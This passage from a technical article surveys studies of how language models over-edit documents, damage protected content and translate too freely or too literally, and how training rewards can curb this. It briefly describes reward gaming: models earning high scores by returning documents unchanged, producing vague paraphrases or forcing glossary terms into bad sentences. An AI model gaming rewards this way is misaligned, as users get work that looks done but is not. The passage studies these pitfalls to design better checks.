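Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since. Current models probably do better, because OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 points in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Other recent tests suggest that the problem remains.

In September 2026, Wu and Wu tested three AI products on 170 edits to spreadsheets, slides and documents. One was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Sol according to the test records. On the 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change correctly, but only 42 of the files passed. In the other eight, a hidden worksheet had become visible, which could be harmless but could also show a client confidential information.

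On 70 medium-difficulty tasks, Codex made all the required changes in 49 but failed the checks on protected content in five of those. None of the products passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which involve a workbook, a presentation and a document at once. They also failed to make many of the required changes in these tasks. The checks may be too strict in places, so a score of zero doesn't mean the files were useless.

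*WordEval* (2026), a test of editing Word documents, gives a more favorable picture of Claude Opus 5. Of the 59 documents that Claude Opus 5 edited incorrectly, only five had a misplaced or unrequested change. Most of the others had the requested element but with the wrong setting or structure. How often a model damages the rest of a file may therefore depend on the file format and editing tools as much as on the model.

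### Editing by replacement

As with quotations, a model can't alter text that it never writes. For small edits, the procedure could look like this:

1. **Save the original** and list the parts that may change.
2. **Ask for replacements.** The model returns each passage it wants to change, copied exactly, with the new version.
3. **Apply them with a program.** The program accepts a replacement only if the old passage occurs exactly once in the document. Otherwise it asks the model for a longer or corrected passage.
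4. **Lock protected fields.** The program can swap account numbers and amounts for labels such as AMOUNT_1 before the model receives the document, then restore them afterwards. If the model needs the real values, the program can leave them in and reject any edit that changes them.
5. **Compare the versions.** The program lists every difference and rejects those outside the permitted parts. A person reads the rest.
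6. **Check totals and identifiers.** The program recalculates sums, counts rows and confirms that each identifier appears as often as it should.

A total can't replace the full comparison. Two errors can cancel out, and swapping two customers' amounts leaves the sum unchanged.

For Office files, the comparison should also cover formulas, hidden sheets and other settings, not just the visible text. In one of Wu and Wu's tasks, a product reportedly replaced a formula for an average with its current result, so the number was right but would no longer update. *DocOps* (2026), another test of document editing, calls this "destructive editing" and also found broken styles and validation rules. A human reader needs to check for deletions inside passages that were allowed to change. In another task, a product changed a payment deadline correctly but dropped the condition that the invoice had to be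 compliant.

The line-number method works better for reorganizing a document. To split a ledger by category, the model returns only a category for each numbered entry, and a program moves the entries and confirms that each one appears exactly once.

There is some evidence against replacement edits. *AiXapply* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways for models to merge a short piece of new code into an existing file. The model either wrote a *diff*, which lists the changed lines with their line numbers, used search-and-replace, as in the procedure above, or wrote out the whole file. The table shows how often each method produced a correct file.

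| Model | Diff | Search-and-replace | Whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 74.9% | 91.6% |
| GLM-5 | 64.9% | 90.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.4% | 86.6% | 94.8% |

Each model had only one attempt, though. A replacement that matches nothing fails visibly, and the model can try again. Damage to a rewritten file is easier to miss, and when DeepSeek rewrote whole files, 54% of its errors were changes outside the requested part. With retries, replacement is probably safer, but the study didn't test that. If replacements keep failing, the model can rewrite the file and a program can keep only the changes to the permitted part.

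In DELEGATE-52, four GPT models scored an average of 6 points worse with editing tools than without them. But even GPT-5.4 wrote out whole files in about half of its tasks, so the result doesn't settle how well small replacements work.

### Training models to make smaller edits

Researchers have started to reward models for small edits, mostly in programming. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible fix. In one example that needed a single changed line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. They measured such over-editing as follows:

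excess = (tokens the model changed − tokens the smallest fix changes) / tokens in the function

This is slightly simplified, because the size of each edit is divided by the length of the longer of the two versions compared. The average excess for frontier models was 0.195, or about 39 unnecessary token changes in a function of 200 tokens. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the excess to 0.131 and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points.

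Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in four ways. Supervised fine-tuning used the smallest fixes as examples. A second version of supervised fine-tuning used the model's own working repairs with the smallest edits. Preference optimization favored the smallest of these repairs over the largest. Reinforcement learning gave a failed repair a reward of −0.2 and a working one 0.1 minus its excess, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure.

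The table shows results on types of bug that weren't in the training data. The last column shows the change on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test.

| Training | Working repairs | Excess in working repairs | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, smallest fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Supervised, own best repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference optimization | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
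| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The model trained on the smallest fixes repaired 93% of familiar bugs but less than half of new ones. Reinforcement learning had the best balance. Excess editing was 0.189 when the reward depended only on whether the code worked, and adding a penalty for large edits cut it by about three quarters. On real Java bugs, the trained model changed 35 tokens per working repair instead of 52 and fixed almost as many bugs, though it fixed only about 7% of the total.

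Like edit similarity, this reward barely penalizes a single wrong digit, since one unnecessary token in a function of 200 costs only 0.005. *CROCODIL* (2026) also rewards small edits to code, but compares their size with the change that a human developer made:

reward = 1 / (1 + α × model's edit size / developer's edit size)

Edit size is (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1), and α sets how steep the penalty is. Making no change gets the highest score, so this reward works only when combined with a reward for completing the task.

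Jiang and colleagues used a reward that starts at 1 and loses 0.25 for each wrong line inside the requested change and 0.35 for each altered line outside it, with a minimum of zero. Three altered lines outside the change bring the reward to zero, so it is the same whether the model alters three of those lines or 300.

Their 4-billion-parameter model merged 65.1% of files correctly before training, 93.8% after reinforcement learning with this reward, and 94.4% after supervised fine-tuning. Based on the published error shares, the untrained model altered something outside the requested change in about 322 of 1,637 files, and each trained version did so in about 38. The special penalty therefore had no visible advantage over training on examples of correct files. On very long files, supervised fine-tuning reached 84% and reinforcement learning 65%, but that test had only 51 files.

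Supervised fine-tuning may have worked better here than in the bug-fixing study because the model received the new code and mostly had to copy the rest. The company behind the tool still chose the reinforcement learning version for its product, after that version did better on the company's own code.

Much less training work exists for contracts, reports and spreadsheets. Laban and colleagues suggest training on the round trips in DELEGATE-52, which a program can score without a reference answer. But a model could earn a perfect score by returning the document unchanged both times, so the program would also have to check that the model had made the requested edit.

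## Translating closely when no identical text exists

A program can check an edited contract by comparing the clauses that were meant to stay unchanged with the original, character by character. A translation changes nearly every word, so someone has to decide in advance what must stay the same.

Courts already require human interpreters to translate closely. The California Rules of Court's *Rule 2.890. Professional conduct for interpreters* requires them to interpret everything a witness says "without embellishing, omitting, or editing". Federal standards published by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida also require them to preserve "the level of language used", so they should translate slang as slang. A code posted by Fairfax County, Virginia, adds that interpreters must correct any of their own errors they discover during the proceedings. An interpreter who tidied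 up a rambling answer would break California's rule, even though it doesn't require word-for-word translation.

### What to specify and how to check it

"Translate this faithfully" could mean several things. The table separates them, because a user may need some and not others.

| What to keep | Example of a failure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, codes and placeholders | "{player_name}" becomes "{nombre}" | A program compares the items in both texts |
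| Fixed terms | A contract's "lessee" becomes "tenant" in one clause | A program searches for the prescribed term, including its inflected forms |
| Completeness | A repetition disappears, or a new adjective appears | Word alignment finds suspicious places, and a bilingual reader checks them |
| Ambiguity, register and errors | A vague answer becomes definite | A bilingual reader checks passages marked in advance |
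| Word-for-word structure | The translation follows normal English word order | Word alignment, or a reader with a grammar |

A game developer mainly needs the first two, since a placeholder such as "{player_name}" must stay unchanged for the game to insert the real name. A court needs everything except word-for-word structure. A linguist documenting a language may need all of them, including word-for-word structure.

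Sometimes even a number has to change in translation. The German "1.500" is "1,500" in English, so the program should compare the numbers' values rather than their characters. For codes and placeholders, it can use temporary labels, as with the account numbers in the previous section.

Suppose a witness says in Spanish, "Me pegó, me pegó con la cosa esa a las 9." Three English versions are possible:

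| Version | Translation |
|---|---|
| Fluent | He hit me with it at 9 p.m. |
| Close | [He/she] hit me, hit me with that thing at 9. |
| Interlinear | me hit me hit with the thing that at the 9 |

The fluent version reads well but drops the repetition and adds "p.m.", which the witness didn't say. It also makes the attacker a man, though "pegó" doesn't show the attacker's sex. English normally needs a subject, so the close version marks the choice in brackets. If the witness later names a woman, the fluent version would create a contradiction that isn't in the testimony. The interlinear version gives one English word for each Spanish word. It's useful for checking the other two but too awkward to read aloud in court.

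### Are language models too literal or too free?

Before chatbots, most translation programs were neural networks trained specifically on pairs of translated sentences. *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (Raunak, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) compared two of these programs with two early GPT models. Given "He survived by the skin of his teeth", an older program translated the idiom into French word for word. GPT-3 wrote "Il a survécu de justesse", which means he only just survived.

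People also compared about 100 pairs of translations by Microsoft Translator and a GPT model in each of six language directions. They judged Microsoft's version more literal in 277 cases, GPT's more literal in 193, and the rest equal, so GPT was somewhat less literal on average.

Two years later, *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models still translated too literally. Three professional translators marked unnatural passages in English-to-Chinese and German-to-English translations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three smaller models. In 45% of the Chinese documents and 51% of the English ones, the marked passages made up more than a fifth of the text.

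Li and colleagues mostly blame supervised fine-tuning. They had the translators examine 500 examples from a widely used training set, and between 34% and 40% had the same problem, depending on the language. They then had GPT-4 polish the reference translations and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the polished versions. When the translators ranked the output of three training methods, this model's average rank for Chinese was 1.4, compared with 2.3 for a model trained on the original references. The experiment shows that training references affect how literally a model translates, but not that they are the only cause.

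GPT-4 also produced more natural text without retraining when it polished its own translations, which reduced the share of unnatural documents from 43% to 25%. Asking it for a natural translation from the start didn't consistently help.

The two findings are compatible because Raunak and colleagues compared language models with older translation programs, while Li and colleagues compared them with what a native speaker would write. A model can translate less literally than Microsoft Translator and still be too literal for a professional translator.

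In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) scored all three on an index from 0 (free) to 1 (literal) that combines six measures. They had eight models translate 960 English passages into 54 languages and regional varieties. NLLB is an older translation program from Meta. The table gives two scores for each model that ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

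| Translator | Literality index |
|---|---|
| Professional translators | 0.582 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.594 to 0.595 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.611 to 0.614 |
| NLLB, larger version | 0.615 |
| NLLB, smaller version | 0.619 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.617 to 0.623 |

Gemma 4, the newest of these models, is much closer in literalness to the human translators than to NLLB, an older program. Qwen3-8B is about as literal as NLLB. The study included no frontier models.

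When Marmonier and colleagues asked the models to improve their own translations several times, the later versions were freer. The Gemma models' fifth versions scored between 0.525 and 0.535, well below the human translators. The models could choose to write two to five versions, and only a sixth as many fifth versions as first versions passed the quality filter, so the averages cover different passages. This could explain part of the drop. Still, asking a model to "improve" a close translation may make it freer.

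Models also edit human translations heavily. They changed 87% to 99% of the drafts they received, although the instructions didn't ask for a freer style, while human editors changed roughly half.

A literal translation isn't necessarily faithful. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a German sentence says that some amplifiers offer impressive authenticity. The verb, "aufwarten", is split in two in this sentence. A model translated only the first part and wrote that the amplifiers "wait with an authenticity", which is closer to the German words but wrong.

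### Additions, omissions and broken placeholders

*Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, gives figures for other kinds of error. Two language models marked errors in translations for 5,000 real requests. The table shows the share of translations with at least one error of each kind, for Tencent's previous model and its new one.

| Error | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Something omitted or added | 21.2% | 5.5% |
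| Mistranslation | 56.0% | 31.8% |
| Wrong term | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| Instruction not followed | 16.5% | 9.8% |

Some of the older model's errors resemble the rewriting described in earlier sections. In an advertisement for a food supplement, it added a phrase about outstanding effectiveness that wasn't in the English. It also read a Chinese person's name as "summer rains".

Tencent separately had people check translations of text from video games. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Hy-MT3 each damaged a placeholder in 0.08% of samples, and GPT-5.5 in 0.15%. GPT-5.5 also broke formatting tags in 0.46% of samples, compared with 0.19% for Gemini and 0.08% for Hy-MT3. These rates are low, but at 0.15%, a game with 100,000 lines of text would have about 150 lines with a damaged placeholder, all of which a program can find.

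Tencent also trained Hy-MT3 to work out the intended text when OCR software has misread an image. This helps a tourist who photographs a menu, but when translating a handwritten statement, the model could also remove the writer's own mistakes.

None of these studies measures how often models keep a speaker's repetitions, vagueness or mistakes. A tester could adapt the altered-text method from the section on measurement by putting into the source text, for example, a repeated phrase, an ambiguous pronoun and a date that contradicts an earlier one. Bilingual readers would then count how many of these the translation keeps.

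### Word alignment and reordering

Most automatic measures of literalness start with *word alignment*, in which a program links each source word to its counterpart in the translation. Three measures follow from the links:

- Unaligned source words = source words without a link / all source words
- Alignment density = links / words in the longer text
- Crossings = pairs of links that cross because the words are in a different order

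The results for the witness's 11-word Spanish sentence are below. I linked the words by hand, and a program might link a few differently.

| Version | Links | Unaligned source words | Density | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 6 | 45% | 0.55 | 1 |
| Close | 9 | 18% | 0.82 | 3 |
| Interlinear | 11 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |

Ranking the versions by density puts them in the right order, but ranking them by crossings makes the fluent version look more literal than the close one. Spanish puts "me" before the verb, so every faithful "hit me" creates a crossing. The fluent version has fewer crossings partly because it drops the repetition.

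Marmonier and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. They tested each measure on English idioms they had translated both literally and naturally. Density was higher for the literal version about 90% of the time. Crossings were the least reliable measure, especially for Japanese and Turkish, so the researchers left them out of the index.

Comparing languages by word order is even less reliable. *Lexical Tone and Word Order Matter in Translation* (2026) measured how far words move between English speech and its translation, and found an average distance of 0.045 for French and 0.241 for Japanese. Japanese grammar requires a different word order, so the larger distance doesn't mean that a Japanese translation is five times as free as a French one.

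A low score on the index that Marmonier and colleagues built could reflect either natural wording or a small error. The index gives the most weight to a measure that compares the meanings of the two texts, so a translation that changes the meaning slightly can look less literal.

Exact matching works only where explicit rules allow a single correct translation. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) gave models an artificial grammar and had them translate sentences with it. One model in the GPT-5 family translated every sentence correctly with the smallest grammar, but fewer than 1% with a grammar about 170 times as large, even when both languages had the same word order. A linguist who wants an interlinear translation based on a long grammar should probably give the model only the rules and dictionary entries that each sentence needs.

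### What people and quality scores reward

People disagree a lot when they give a translation a single score. In Tencent's study, ten annotators studying English scored 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points. Professional evaluations therefore often use *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), in which an annotator marks the exact words that are wrong and labels each error's type and severity. This is slower, but a court could see that a translation has one serious omission, not just that it scored 82.

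Researchers also train programs to predict human ratings. A popular one, CometKiwi, needs only the source and the translation. The evidence mostly suggests that such programs favor accuracy over fluency. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) looked at pairs of translation systems in which one was more accurate and the other more fluent. The largest version of CometKiwi scored the more accurate system higher in 78% of these pairs, and another program, MetricX-24, did so in 64%.

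*Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) found a similar pattern in paragraphs from 106 novels. It measured fluency by how closely their grammar resembled that of novels written in English. CometKiwi scores were slightly lower for more fluent paragraphs, with a correlation of −0.04.

But accuracy here means preserving the meaning, which a paraphrase can do. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, give an example from a translation contest with prescribed terms. The English text contains "both the boot lid and the trunk lid", and the glossary gives the same Polish term for both, so a translation that follows it has to repeat the term, which sounds silly. The quality metric CometKiwi scored a version with a synonym 0.13 higher, although the synonym violated the glossary.

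Using such a score as the only training reward can make the problem worse. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), models trained this way began to produce vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. Their scores rose, but their BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences match a reference translation, fell quickly. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) proves that accuracy and naturalness trade off against each other and recommends reporting them separately. For close translation, the exact checks on numbers and terms should also be reported separately.

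### Training models to use prescribed terms

Early systems used constrained decoding to force the required terms into a translation, which was slow and often made the sentence worse. Most developers now train the model to follow a glossary in the prompt.

Liao and Melero found that many of the usual training examples teach very little, because the glossary asks for the term the model would have used anyway. Their method keeps only the useful ones:

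1. The model translates each example without the glossary.
2. A program checks whether the translation already contains the prescribed terms.
3. If it does, the program discards the example. This removed 47.5% of the data.
4. The model trains on the remaining examples, with the glossary in the prompt.

In a test of this, several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model were each trained on 76,000 terminology examples. The version trained only on easy examples used 78.7% of the prescribed terms, and the one trained only on hard examples used 89.9%, with no loss in overall translation quality. Choosing examples at random came within 1.3 points of the hard examples, because the collection already contained many hard ones.

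Liao and Melero's contest system also revises its weaker sentences. It accepts a revision only if the CometKiwi score rises and the document doesn't lose any prescribed terms. The system used 94.2% of the terms, compared with 96.4% for the human reference translation.

### Rewards and preference pairs

Liu, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *Lingua Custodia's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task*, used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, with a reward that combines quality and terms:

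reward = (BLEU / 100 + prescribed terms used / all prescribed terms) / 2

They first fine-tuned two small models on 30,000 examples, then trained them with GRPO on another 3,000, using 16 translations per prompt. The table shows the results for translation from English to German.

| Model | Terms used | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 55.3% | 0.798 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 55.4% | 0.776 |
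| Qwen3-4B, then GRPO | 70.5% | 0.706 |
| Gemma3-4B, original | 55.6% | 0.789 |
| Gemma3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 55.6% | 0.792 |
| Gemma3-4B, then GRPO | 69.8% | 0.787 |

GRPO greatly increased the use of prescribed terms, but Qwen's translations scored clearly worse on CometKiwi. This may be partly because the reward weights term use and BLEU equally. If a sentence has one prescribed term, missing it lowers the reward by 0.5, as much as dropping from a perfect BLEU score to zero. A model can get a higher reward by forcing the term into a bad sentence than by writing a good sentence without it.

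The reward also counts a term only if it appears exactly as in the glossary. In German or Russian, correct grammar often requires a different ending, so the model could lose credit for inflecting the term properly. Liao and Melero avoided teaching the model to leave terms uninflected by putting dictionary forms in the glossary and keeping the inflected forms in the training translations.

Other developers have added different checks. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) combines two quality scores with a reward for matching the reference translation on key terms. A program finds these terms by word alignment. *Mending the Holes* (2026) combines a quality score with checks on word alignment and the output language, so that a model can't get a high reward by leaving text untranslated.

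Adding more checks doesn't always help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), adding BLEU to a reward for Tibetan–Chinese translation lowered the similarity in meaning from 0.72 to 0.62. This comparison favors the original reward, which was also based on similarity in meaning. Still, a BLEU reward penalizes any correct translation that differs from the reference.

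For numbers and placeholders, the exact check could be a condition for any reward, as suggested earlier for quotations:

reward = protected items correct (1 or 0) × (quality + share of terms used) / 2

A fluent translation with a wrong dose would then get no reward. Early in training, the share of correct items could replace the 1 or 0, so that failed attempts at a sentence don't all get the same reward. None of these studies tested this exact formula.

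For preference optimization, the two translations in a pair could differ in one place, like the quotation pairs suggested earlier, with the preferred one keeping a repetition that the rejected one drops. Translators' corrections of machine output are a convenient source of pairs, and *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) uses them for terms with several possible translations. But ordinary corrections may train the model to translate more freely. In the data that Marmonier and colleagues studied, 44% of the human editors' changes made a translation freer and only 29% made it more literal. A developer training a model for court documents should therefore use corrections from people working under court rules, or select only those that restore something from the source.
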